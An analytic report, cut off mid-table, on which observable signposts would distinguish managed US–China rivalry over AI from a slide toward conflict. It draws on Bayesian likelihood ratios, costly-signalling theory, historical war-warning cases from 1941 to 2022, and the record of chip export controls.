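# Signposts for telling managed US–China rivalry from a slide toward conflict over AI

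## What a signpost is and how its reliability is judged

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the other's progress as a national security issue. Washington limits China's access to the best AI chips through export controls, which require a government licence to sell or transfer certain goods, software or services abroad. Beijing has replied with controls of its own. But the two countries still trade on a large scale, and their leaders still meet. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the leaders discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

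A signpost is an observable event or measure, chosen in advance, that is more likely in one possible future than in another. Intelligence analysts also call this an "indicator". Candidates for judging whether the US–China rivalry will stay within bounds or end in war include new export controls, a break in official AI talks, military exercises around Taiwan, prosecutions for espionage, leaders' language about AI, and steps to guard or threaten the data centres where companies train AI systems. All of these make headlines, but most can also happen in years when no war follows, so being newsworthy doesn't make them good evidence about the chance of war.

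### Four states of the rivalry

Loose definitions can make even a good signpost unreliable. During the Cold War, the US government's National Indications Center, which watched for signs of a Soviet attack, asked five specialists to score the same warning signs against seven possible courses of action. Ramsey and Boerner, in *A Study in Indications Methodology*, report that some of the disagreement arose because the specialists interpreted the terms defining those courses differently. After they clarified the terms and scored again, much of that disagreement disappeared. The four states that follow need equally clear definitions.

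Managed rivalry is hard competition in which both states keep channels open, bargain over their measures and avoid force. An observer would expect scheduled meetings to take place, one side to suspend or relax controls in exchange for something, and military encounters to end without shots. None of this requires goodwill. The CNAS researchers expect constant tension between rivalry and the need for some coordination, and they advise governments to manage that tension rather than choose between "unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation".

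In mutual deterrence, each side holds back from attack mainly because it expects unacceptable retaliation. This is hard to recognise because two nuclear powers always deter each other to some degree, even while they bargain. If talks have lapsed and neither side offers concessions, yet both keep their forces in check and advertise their ability to retaliate, fear of retaliation is probably the main reason for their restraint.

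A slide toward conflict is a series of steps that makes the use of force between the two states steadily more likely. Each step stays in place and makes the next one easier to take or makes it harder to reverse course, so a single alarming week does not qualify. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) uses the related term "strategic risks" for increased risks of armed conflict or the threat of nuclear war. Technology alone can raise such risks, for instance when military AI shortens the time for a decision, but a slide also requires the two governments to be taking steps.

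Conflict over AI means armed force or destructive sabotage in which the other side's AI progress is a main motive. Wrecking a data centre would count, but stealing a model's design or blocking a chip sale would not. The purest case would be a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage and made before the rival poses an immediate threat. The idea has reached mainstream policy work. The 2026 CNAS study recommends an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks. Such an intervention need not involve an attack, and recommending an exercise falls far short of planning to intervene.

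A sign can be good evidence of an approaching war but almost worthless as evidence of a conflict over AI. Beijing claims self-governing Taiwan as Chinese territory, for example, and the danger of war there is far older than modern AI. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) records that American intelligence agencies already kept a special list of warning signs for the Taiwan Strait in the 1950s. A war could start over the island's political status or a collision at sea, with AI playing no part in the decision. Sabotage of an AI laboratory could also happen while the strait was quiet.

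A 10% chance of a war over Taiwan does not imply a 10% chance of a conflict over AI. The second estimate depends on how often AI would be a main motive in such a war, plus the chance of AI-related attacks that have nothing to do with Taiwan. AI's role as a motive is hard to judge, because Taiwanese factories make most of the world's most advanced chips and a government could have several motives at once. The choice of targets, the demands that came before the attack, and whether its timing followed events in AI or in Taiwanese politics would be better clues to motive than ships and aircraft, which reveal little about it.

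### How analysts build signpost lists

The CIA teaches the method under the name "indicators or signposts of change" in *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual of step-by-step techniques for analysts who must judge foreign governments that hide their intentions and capabilities. The practice is older than the name. Cynthia Grabo, a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 who specialised in warning of attack, dates the first lists to about 1948, when the agencies began writing down what the Soviet Union might do before starting a war.

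A country preparing for war must first supply its forces, move or at least alert them, and give the order. It will probably do other things too, such as preparing its public. Analysts list these actions beforehand, as specifically as they can, so a heading like "mobilization of manpower" may become a dozen items. Grabo names three sources for the items: logic and long historical precedent, knowledge of the particular country's military doctrine, and the way that country behaved in a recent war or crisis. Past behaviour is as valuable as doctrine, but it is usually harder to get information about. It is most useful when the crisis ended in fighting, because if the crisis faded, analysts cannot be sure which of the moves they observed were real preparations.

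That is a serious handicap here. American and Chinese forces last fought a war against each other in Korea, from 1950 to 1953, and by the early 1970s Grabo was already warning that China's entry into that war was not an absolute guide to how it would act in future. No country has yet fought a war mainly over AI. Any list of signposts for this rivalry therefore relies on logic and doctrine, with little chance of being tested against a real case.

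Later practitioners added rules for choosing the items. In the standard handbook, excerpted at length in Sheen's *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson say that an indicator should be observable, valid (relevant to the outcome and inconsistent with at least some alternatives), reliable (different people collecting the data see the same thing), stable over time, and unique (measuring only one thing). They also want analysts to write down in advance the threshold at which they would change their minds, because people who have taken a position tend to explain away new evidence, and change often comes so gradually that nobody notices when it becomes important.

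A threshold usually needs a number and a date. *Introducing Foretell* (2020), which describes a public forecasting project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets out one way to arrive at them. It starts from a scenario, such as a new Cold War with China, and names a "predictor" of movement toward it, such as rising US–China tensions. It then attaches "metrics" to the predictor, such as total trade between the two countries by 31 December 2020. The project asked for several metrics per predictor because no single metric captures a predictor fully.

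Grabo acknowledged that even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the actions on a watch list, and that the best intelligence service will observe a still smaller fraction. In Grabo's experience, ticking off items had never produced a warning by itself, and the list was "a tool but not a panacea". Official enthusiasm for such methods is also weak evidence that they work, since *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that the techniques had received little systematic evaluation.

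### Five tests for a signpost

Heuer and Pherson wrote for agencies with spies and satellites. Someone who follows the rivalry through newspapers and official documents needs a somewhat different set of questions:

- Discrimination: how much more probable is the sign in a slide than in managed rivalry?
- Lead time: how long is the interval between the sign becoming visible and the event it warns of?
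- Cost of faking: what would a government lose by producing the sign without meaning it?
- Other causes: how many ordinary explanations does the sign have?
- Public data: can an outsider observe it promptly and count it the same way each time?

The answers come in degrees. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) similarly places warning as a whole on a spectrum from full success to complete failure.

### Discrimination and the likelihood ratio

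Discrimination comes first because a sign that fails this test is useless even if it meets every other criterion. The training slides in Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012) define an indicator of an event strictly, as a set of observable conditions whose joint occurrence "would be very unlikely without" that event. To find the signs that come closest to this standard, analysts can use a table that Heuer and Pherson call the Indicators Validator. The analysts list the possible futures across the top and the candidate signs down the side, then rate how likely each sign is to appear in each future, on a five-step scale from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". They keep the signs with the most "unlikely" and "highly unlikely" ratings, because those signs rule out some of the futures, and discard any sign that could appear in all of them.

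The likelihood ratio turns the same comparison into a number. It is the probability of the sign if a slide is under way, divided by its probability if the rivalry is still managed. A ratio of 1 means the sign carries no information. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

where the odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Jack Zlotnick promoted the theorem inside the CIA decades ago. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, starts from the fact that analysts work with incomplete evidence and so have to deal in probabilities anyway. Evidence rarely settles a case, as Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, observes; it usually shifts a hypothesis up or down the scale.

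Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer starts with a 5% probability that a slide is under way. This starting figure, called the prior, should rest on the base rate, which is how often slides happen in comparable cases. The observer then sees a sign that appears in 60% of slides and 40% of managed rivalries. Out of 1,000 similar rivalries, 50 are sliding, and 30 of those show the sign. The other 950 are managed, and 380 of those show it. The sign therefore appears in 410 cases, of which 30 are slides, so the estimate rises from 5% to about 7%.

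The jump is smaller than many people would expect from a figure of 60%, because the ratio is only 1.5 and managed cases are so much more common that they make up most of the cases showing the sign. With a ratio of 10 (say 60% against 6%), only 57 managed cases show the sign, and the estimate rises to about 34%. Raising a 5% prior to an even chance would take a ratio of 19.

The starting point matters as much as the sign, as these equally illustrative figures show:

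| Estimate before the sign | After a sign with ratio 1.5 | After a sign with ratio 3 | After a sign with ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 3% | 9% |
| 5% | 7% | 14% | 34% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 71% |

Two people can thus agree completely about what a sign is worth and still end up far apart. Silence counts as well. If the sign with the 60% and 40% probabilities fails to appear, the 5% estimate drops to a little over 3%. (Several signs together raise a further problem, because they may share a cause.)

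The weak point is that the probabilities behind the ratios are judgements, since nobody has records of 1,000 similar rivalries. The National Indications Center's experiment gives some idea of how good such judgements are. Ramsey and Boerner took 28 indicators from a list of 123, and each of the five specialists scored every one against all seven hypotheses, from +2 (strong support) to −2 (strong evidence against). The five agreed closely on many indicators but hardly at all on others, and some of those differences remained after every attempt to resolve them.

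A further step compared average scores on eight of the indicators to see which hypotheses they could distinguish. Surprise attack, pre-emptive attack and escalation to general war each had a distinctive profile. Limited war and guerrilla war had nearly the same profile, and "diplomatic crisis with no military intent" was close to both. This is a problem for people watching Washington and Beijing, who most need to distinguish a bad diplomatic crisis from an approaching limited war. But the result is only a caution, because it rests on eight Soviet indicators and five people's opinions and was not checked against later events.

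Intelligence officers who applied Bayes' theorem to live problems also had doubts. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account of such trials in a CIA publication, describes the results on the Middle East, the most complex of its subjects, as less satisfying than those on two other problems. Likelihood ratios are probably best used as rough estimates. An observer who cannot tell whether a ratio is 1.5 or 2 can often tell that it is nowhere near 10, which is enough to avoid giving a headline too much weight.

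### Costly signals and cheap talk

How hard a signpost is to fake matters because governments know that others are watching. A leader unwilling to fight has good reason to sound willing, so listeners should discount words that are easy to say, which political scientists call cheap talk. A costly signal is a statement or act so expensive or hard to reverse that a state would be unlikely to make it without meaning it.

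*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, and cannot recover the money whatever happens next. Or a leader can tie hands, typically by making a public threat, which does the leader political damage at home only if somebody challenges it and the leader backs down. In the paper's game-theoretic model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that they never send one and then fail to respond when challenged. They also do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. For an observer, then, a threat that ties a leader's hands is evidence of resolve but also makes war more likely.

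Fearon's model rules out bluffing, but he acknowledged that this logic does not operate in every real case and listed the reason as a puzzle. Mobilisation, the textbook sunk cost, may partly explain this. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilisation also raises the chance of winning, so it ties a state's hands as well as sinking costs. In a model with both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. Expensive troop movements deserve more weight than speeches, but they do not prove intent.

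The size of the cost matters too. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two kinds to Fearon's pair: instalment costs, which a government commits itself to incur over time, and reducible costs, which it incurs now but can recover by carrying out its threat. In Quek's experiments, sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs raised a signal's credibility sharply when they were high but not at all when they were low. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. A lasting ban on chip exports looks like an instalment cost, since the exporting country's firms lose sales for as long as it stays in force. But the government can end those losses by lifting the ban, so the ban is a weaker commitment than the size of the losses suggests.

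Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, doubts that states often tie their hands. Drawing mainly on Cold War crises, Reiter argues that leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war and so prefer commitments they can back out of. If that is right, observers will seldom see a binding threat, and the absence of one is weak evidence of whether a government is prepared to fight.

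Cheap talk can still be informative. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, models a crisis in which a threatened state can build arms, realign its alliances or strike first, as well as resist or give way. Hostile statements can carry information because they may provoke any of these responses, which gives a government that does not mean them a reason to keep quiet. In the model, a state determined to fight may also keep quiet, even where revealing its intentions would have avoided the war, so silence is poor evidence of peace.

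Theories of costly signals mostly concern governments that want others to believe them. A government planning a surprise wants to hide its intentions, so the test has to cover faked calm as well as faked anger. The Cold War list included "sudden shifts, especially in crises, to softer propaganda themes" as a sign of danger, and in the experiment this item helped to separate the general-war hypotheses from the limited ones. Ramsey and Boerner suggest that Moscow might soften its tone to get the United States to lower its guard. Physical preparations are harder to fake in either direction, because a state can easily soften its language but cannot easily do without fuel, ammunition and forward units if it really intends to attack.

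### Lead time, other causes and public data

Warning lists once divided signs into long-range, intermediate and short-range. Most had dropped these categories by the time Grabo wrote, because events repeatedly failed to fit them. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had moved to the border on 7–8 May and waited there for more than three months, whereas the preparations in Hungary in 1956 took a few days. Lead time is therefore better stated as a range than as a single figure. Signs with longer lead times also tend to have poorer discrimination. Grabo's example of a sign that comes too early is a programme to build large numbers of submarines, which may precede a war by many years or not be followed by one at all. The order to attack discriminates almost perfectly but leaves hardly any time to react.

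Counting other causes overlaps with discrimination, since every innocent explanation makes the sign more common in managed rivalry and lowers the ratio. The count is still useful because an observer who has named the ordinary causes can often improve the sign by narrowing it to cases those causes would not produce. A new export rule, for example, may come from industry lobbying, an approaching election or a wish for leverage in trade talks. A spy trial may open this month because an investigation that began years ago has reached court. Mutual deterrence is another possible cause, since a state that expects to deter its rival for decades has its own reasons to protect important sites and keep forces ready. The acts of one's own side should also be counted. Grabo wanted analysts to enter them in the same chronology as the adversary's because they might explain the adversary's next move.

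A signpost can be no more reliable than the public data behind it. Grabo thought that even intelligence services saw only a tiny part of what was happening from day to day. Their regular assurances that a situation was normal were usually correct, but mainly because things are normal about 95% of the time, and the assurances would probably have been right even if no information had come in. Outsiders see even less, and their view is uneven because governments publish new regulations in full, announce the arrests they are proud of and keep the content of talks secret. Reports also arrive late, so a chronology should order events by when they happened rather than when they became known.

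Publishing indicators has another drawback, according to Pherson Associates, because targets learn them and adapt. Any government can read a published list and avoid the items on it, or produce them on purpose. Gaps in the record matter most when no sign has been observed. The fall from 5% to about 3% in the worked example assumes that the observer would have noticed the sign if it had occurred. If a government could have hidden the sign, its absence justifies a smaller fall, or none.

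## How warning signs performed before four earlier wars and war scares

Evidence about how well signposts work has to come from conflicts that did not involve AI. Four episodes between 1941 and 2022 are useful because they involve an embargo on a vital good, diplomatic talks, military exercises and a formal checklist. War followed in 1941, 1973 and 2022, but not in 1983 or the spring of 2021, when some of the same signs appeared.

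### The oil embargo and the Washington talks, 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the United States responded by restricting exports in steps. It required licences for aviation fuel and some scrap metal from the summer of 1940 and stopped most sales of scrap iron and steel that autumn. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Officials then refused to release money for oil, and by August the partial restriction had become a near-total embargo.

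Japan bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States and held reserves for about two years, or less in a major war. Each month of waiting weakened its navy, while its forces could reach the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. On 6 September 1941, its leaders decided to prepare for war in case talks failed. On 5 November, they decided to attack in early December if there was still no agreement.

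An embargo alone is not a reliable sign of coming war. The United States has embargoed Cuba since the early 1960s and restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc for most of the Cold War, and neither policy led to war. The oil embargo on Japan, which preceded war by a little over four months, was more dangerous because Japan could not replace the oil by trade but could hope to seize it, and because its shrinking stocks gave its leaders a date after which a war would be harder to win. Those conditions are more informative than the announcement of an embargo. The embargo also changed Japan's choices, so it was a cause of the war as well as a sign of it.

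The talks in Washington were a poor guide to whether Japan would attack. American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages, and on 22 November they learned that Tokyo had given its envoys until the 29th to reach agreement, after which things would happen "automatically". The carriers sailed for Hawaii on the 26th. Two days later Tokyo told the envoys not to give the impression that negotiations had broken off. The envoys delivered Japan's final note on 7 December, about an hour after the first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor. Meetings would have gone on whether Japan intended to settle or to attack, so the fact that they continued had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The secret deadline and an early December order for Japanese embassies to destroy their codes were far more informative, but the public could not have known of either.

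American commanders did expect a war. On 27 November the Navy Department sent its Pacific commanders a war warning that named the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula and Borneo as possible targets, but not Hawaii. *Pearl Harbor* (1962), by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, gives the classic explanation of the surprise. It separates signals, the clues that pointed to the actual attack, from noise, the mass of clues that pointed elsewhere. Wohlstetter showed that some signals were spread across different agencies, some moved slowly through the bureaucracy, and secrecy rules kept others from the people who needed them. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* adds that earlier false alarms had lowered the Americans' guard, and that planners struggled to believe Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

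Even a better reading of the signals before Pearl Harbor would have left a choice between warning immediately and waiting to learn more. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies decision analysis to the attack and treats warning as this choice. The right time to warn depends on how fast the crisis is moving as well as on the probability of an attack.

### Egypt's exercise, 1973

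Israel's defence in 1973 relied on reservists, who needed time to reach their units, so a late warning was almost as bad as none. The director of military intelligence, Eliyahu Zeira, had assured the army that it would get enough warning to call up the reservists in an orderly way. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the war, found no grounds for such an absolute promise.

Egypt had massed troops and held exercises near the Suez Canal before. In the spring of 1973 Israel had taken costly precautions against an attack that did not come, which gave more credibility to the analysts who had doubted it would. When another exercise began on 1 October, some Israeli officers were uneasy because the Soviet Union, Egypt's arms supplier, had used an exercise as cover for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), they begged Zeira to switch on secret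 intelligence sources called the "special means", and he refused until the morning of the attack.

There were several reasons to doubt that this was another drill:

- The deployment along the front was larger than any before it, and the forces faced the Israeli lines, as the Agranat Commission noted.
- Some of the activity took place outside the area of the exercise. The head of signals intelligence, Yoel Ben-Porat, later testified to this, as Cohen (2014) reported.
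- Soviet families were leaving Egypt and Syria. In The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*, Zeira's failings include not fully disclosing this intelligence.
- On 4 October Ashraf Marwan, an Israeli agent close to Egypt's president, warned that the army would use an exercise to launch a surprise attack, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency.

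Military intelligence explained the signs away because it held to what Israelis called "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Keinon reported in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that an officer who predicted a Syrian attack was reprimanded. On 5 October the official estimate of war was still "low probability" or even "lower than low". Zeira changed that judgement at about 4.30 the next morning and expected the attack at 18.00. It came at about 14.00, so the army had about nine and a half hours for preparations it had planned to make over days.

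The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* disputes the Commission's emphasis, arguing that documents from the period disprove the story that dogma blinded the analysts. It also points out that one commissioner, hours before agreeing to serve, had asked whether the prime minister would offer a cabinet post. That may weaken the case against the analysts, but the exercise still worked as cover. An exercise that happens most years is weak evidence of war, and an attacker can make it weaker by holding exercises more often. The differences between the 1973 exercise and earlier ones deserved attention, and an observer can measure such differences only by keeping records of routine exercises too.

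### Project RYAN and its checklist, 1981–84

Stalin received many accurate warnings of the German invasion of June 1941 but chose the most comforting interpretation of them. The Soviet Union learned from that surprise. According to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study for the CIA, Soviet intelligence went to the other extreme four decades later and explicitly made worst-case assumptions when searching for signs of an American attack.

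In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told its officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear strike. The effort to detect it was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". It became more urgent in February 1983, with new American Pershing II missiles due to arrive in West Germany. Moscow calculated that they could reach Soviet targets in four to six minutes. Unredacted (2014) describes the list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks that KGB stations abroad received.

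The premise, that even a secret decision to attack would require some visible preparations, was sensible. The trouble lay in the items. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) included these:

- an unusual number of official cars parked at the White House
- former presidents arriving in Washington
- officials leaving receptions and dinners at the same moment
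- mass campaigns for blood donation
- the closing of the largest museums, perhaps on the pretext of repairs
- mass slaughter of livestock and long-term storage of the meat

The finished catalogue had 292 indicators, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*. Many had obvious innocent causes, and indicators were often defined as more activity "than usual", with no figures for what was usual. Some rested on mistakes. Fischer relates that the KGB told its London station to watch the price donor centres paid for blood, but British donors were not paid. The catalogue also contained far better signs, such as crews loading nuclear bombs onto aircraft that were not part of the alert force. But the KGB was by then poor at recruiting well-placed agents and told its officers to look for lit windows and official cars, so the signs that were easiest to observe got the most attention.

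Several items in the catalogue resemble signs that people now watch for between the United States and China. They include a sharp increase in anti-Soviet propaganda, the expulsion of Soviet staff and extra physical protection for important industrial sites. In 1983, Western and other governments expelled 147 Soviet intelligence officers, 41 of them from France. An analyst using the catalogue would have counted these expulsions as a step toward nuclear war. But Fischer attributes most of the expulsions of the early 1980s to a coordinated crackdown on the theft of Western science and technology.

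The collection rules made matters worse. Officers had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it, according to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Headquarters therefore received alarming reports without learning that the officers doubted them. A later American review described a cycle in which leaders' anxiety led to more reporting, which made them more anxious. The remedy would have been to require each station to report how credible it thought a sign was and how often it occurred in an ordinary month.

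The reports' influence is uncertain. Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, recalled that they went into daily briefings for the Politburo, the Soviet leadership. But Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't*, which draws on East European archives, describes RYAN in 1983 as an unfinished research project to build a computer system for weighing such data. Its designers were still arguing about which indicators to include and did not settle the list until 1986. Both accounts can be right, since officers could collect and forward reports before anyone had a method for weighing them.

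### How close Able Archer 83 came to war

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. Tension was already high because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people. Gordievsky later said that on 8 or 9 November KGB headquarters sent a flash telegram wrongly reporting that American bases had gone on alert. It listed a countdown to a nuclear first strike as one possible explanation.

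The case that this was a near miss rests mainly on Gordievsky and on American intelligence. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who was responsible for US Air Force intelligence in Europe, learned after the exercise that units of the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on high alert, including "preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons" (quoted in Insider's *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war*, 2021). In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". The National Security Archive, a research institute that fought for 12 years to have the board's report released, regards it as the strongest evidence that the danger was real.

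Sceptics answer that nearly all of this evidence shows what Westerners thought the Soviets believed. Miles found that East German and Czechoslovak intelligence understood the exercise's script and treated it as routine. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war, and a Soviet general staff officer recalled that his side monitored NATO's nuclear release circuits and expected to recognise a real order. The Warsaw Pact alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to simulated nuclear use, when a real attack would have been easiest to hide. At its next meeting, on 15 November, the Politburo discussed domestic business. According to a reply in War on the Rocks, the American evidence about the aircraft on alert included a self-protection jamming pod, which does not prove that they carried nuclear weapons.

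The sceptics are more convincing about the Politburo. No document shows it considering a pre-emptive strike, and the timing of the alert is hard to reconcile with real fear of an attack. They are less convincing if they mean that nobody was afraid. Fischer doubts that Able Archer made much impression on the Kremlin but still concludes that the wider war scare was genuine. The KGB's archives remain closed to most researchers, so the question could reopen.

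On either view, the exercise was a false alarm for anyone who took it as a sign of attack. The Soviets could tell because they had sources closer to the decision than counts of parked cars. The episode also shows how responding to one warning sign can create another. Perroots advised against raising the readiness of American forces in response to the Soviet activity. In 1989 he asked what might have happened if those forces had raised their readiness, since Soviet officers would then have seen a real alert during a simulated nuclear war.

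### Russia's two build-ups, 2021–22

In late March 2021 Russia began moving troops and heavy equipment toward Ukraine and into Crimea, which it had seized in 2014. The defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, called the movements a test of readiness. President Joe Biden phoned President Vladimir Putin on 13 April and proposed a summit, and on 22 April Shoigu ordered the troops back to base. A second build-up became visible at the end of October, and Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

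| Sign | Spring 2021 | Autumn and winter 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Troops near Ukraine | About 100,000 | About 100,000 at New Year; 169,000–190,000 by 18 February in a US estimate that included separatist and internal security forces |
| Position | Mainly western Russia and Crimea | The same areas, plus Belarus from January |
| Stated purpose | Readiness test | Exercises, including one with Belarus that was due to end on 20 February |
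| Demands | Warnings to Ukraine and NATO | Two draft treaties, published on 17 December |
| Diplomats in Kyiv | No evacuation | Russian and American families leave in January |
| Announced withdrawal | 22 April, partly carried out | 15 February, contradicted by NATO and US observations |

For months the size of the force did not distinguish the two cases. The presence of medical units did not either, since satellite photographs had shown a military hospital in Crimea in April 2021. The spring withdrawal was also ambiguous, because one Russian army left much of its equipment at a training ground near Voronezh, within reach of the border.

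Russia's draft treaties, published ten weeks before the invasion, were the earliest clear public difference. In them, Russia demanded that NATO admit no new members and pull its forces back from countries that had joined since 1997. NATO was almost certain to refuse, and publishing the demands made it more embarrassing for Moscow to accept the refusal and do nothing. But the treaties, like the troops, were still consistent with a plan to frighten the West into concessions.

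The deployment to Belarus was harder to explain as pressure alone. Russia brought units thousands of kilometres from its Far East to a place with the shortest route to Kyiv, and they stayed after the exercise ended on 20 February. In late January, American officials said that Russia had also moved blood supplies toward the border, which a Ukrainian deputy defence minister denied. If true, this was a much better sign than RYAN's blood drives, because refrigerated blood keeps for about six weeks and a government that sends it to units in the field will soon have to use it or throw it away.

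Diplomacy continued until shortly before the invasion. American and Russian officials met in Geneva in January, and the French and German leaders visited Moscow in February. The American secretary of state was due to meet the Russian foreign minister on the day of the invasion, and cancelled only two days before. As in 1941, the talks were of little help in judging whether war was coming. In the spring of 2021, both sides had at least moved. The United States offered a summit and Russia then ordered its troops to withdraw, although the offer may not have caused the order.

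Governments with access to much of the same evidence disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Washington and London predicted an invasion, partly because they had secret intelligence about Russian plans. French intelligence was doubtful. The head of the French armed forces later explained that it had expected the conquest of Ukraine to be monstrously expensive and thought Russia had other options. American planners had reasoned similarly about Japan in 1941, as had the Israelis about the Arab states in 1973. Brookings' *The Fog of Certainty* summarises the Israeli view as the belief that Arab states would not start a war they could not win. The French were right about the cost, but in all three cases the attacker either judged its chances differently or thought that waiting would be worse. The argument that a war would be irrational therefore deserves only modest weight.

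### What four cases can support

Before all three wars, someone moved people or secrets out of danger. Japan's embassies destroyed their codes, Soviet families left Egypt and Syria, and Russian diplomats' families left Kyiv. Three cases are too few to show that this is the best sign. Even in a random sample of three wars, a sign that precedes only 37% of wars would appear before all three about one time in twenty. This sample isn't random, because historians study these wars for having surprised someone, and people looking back at a surprise tend to find the clues that fit.

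Cases that ended in war also give only half of a likelihood ratio, because they cannot show how often a sign appears when no war follows. In the spring of 2002 the United States and Britain urged their citizens to leave India during India's military stand-off with Pakistan, and no war broke out. The two false alarms included here help a little, but a proper estimate would need a count of all the embargoes, exercises and evacuations that were not followed by war, including those now forgotten.

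The cases are also not independent of one another. The men who built RYAN had lived through the German invasion of 1941, and the Israeli officers who distrusted the Egyptian exercise were thinking of Czechoslovakia. All four episodes concern attacks by large conventional forces or nuclear missiles, which require large preparations that are hard to hide. A few saboteurs or hackers could attack a data centre without calling up reservists or moving blood supplies.

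## The pace of export controls and retaliation

Export controls are worth watching for signs of war, partly because Japan attacked the United States a little over four months after the American oil embargo of 1941. They are also easier to follow than most government decisions because officials usually publish them with dates. But since 2022, Washington and Beijing have suspended or withdrawn many of their controls within a year of imposing them, so the number of new rules can rise while trade in the controlled goods gets easier.

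### How chip controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most American export controls. Its first broad rule on AI chips came on 7 October 2022. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking. Exporters must apply for a licence to send such a chip to China, and the result depends largely on the review policy. BIS refuses almost every application under a "presumption of denial", but under "case-by-case review" it may approve one if the buyer and the intended use meet its conditions.

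BIS decides whether a chip is controlled mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The threshold in 2022 was 4,800. The H200, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, scores a little under 16,000.

Chip companies design products to stay under export-control thresholds. The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing power and the speed of their links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower links. BIS dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023. Nvidia then offered the H20, which has much less computing power but fast memory, and is better suited to running AI models than to training them. Many new rules close gaps like these in earlier ones, and a government would issue them whether or not it expected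 a war.

Other controls depend on who the customer is. The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled American goods without a licence. Some rules also cover goods made abroad with American technology. Since November 2023 the chip controls have applied to overseas subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. BIS repeated this in May 2026 because exporters were confused, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). Someone counting announcements could easily have recorded that guidance as a new restriction.

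China also uses licences. Its main leverage is over minerals, especially rare earths, a group of 17 metals needed for strong magnets and many electronic parts. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

### Measuring the pace

The simplest measure is the number of rules per year. The United States published one main rule tightening controls on AI chips, or on the companies allowed to receive them, in each year from 2022 to 2024, three in 2025, and one in 2026 up to early December. Counting companion rules and corrections separately would give higher figures.

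By this measure 2025 was the most hostile year, but by the end of it Washington had withdrawn, suspended or declined to enforce four of the five main restrictions it imposed that year on Chinese access to chips or chip design, counting two imposed by letter. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in January, created a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and for the weights (the learned numerical settings) of some AI models, but BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, also issued that January, survived and made chip factories check their customers more carefully.

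The number of names added to the Entity List is a poor guide to severity. BIS added 140 organisations in one day in December 2024. The affiliates rule of September 2025 added no names, but it extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on the list, which would have affected far more businesses. A useful record therefore needs to show how broad each measure was, what later happened to it, and how quickly the other side responded.

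| Date | Measure | Reply or later fate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US controls on advanced chips and chipmaking | China complains to the World Trade Organization in December |
| October 2023 | US closes gaps in the 2022 rule | China announces graphite licensing three days later |
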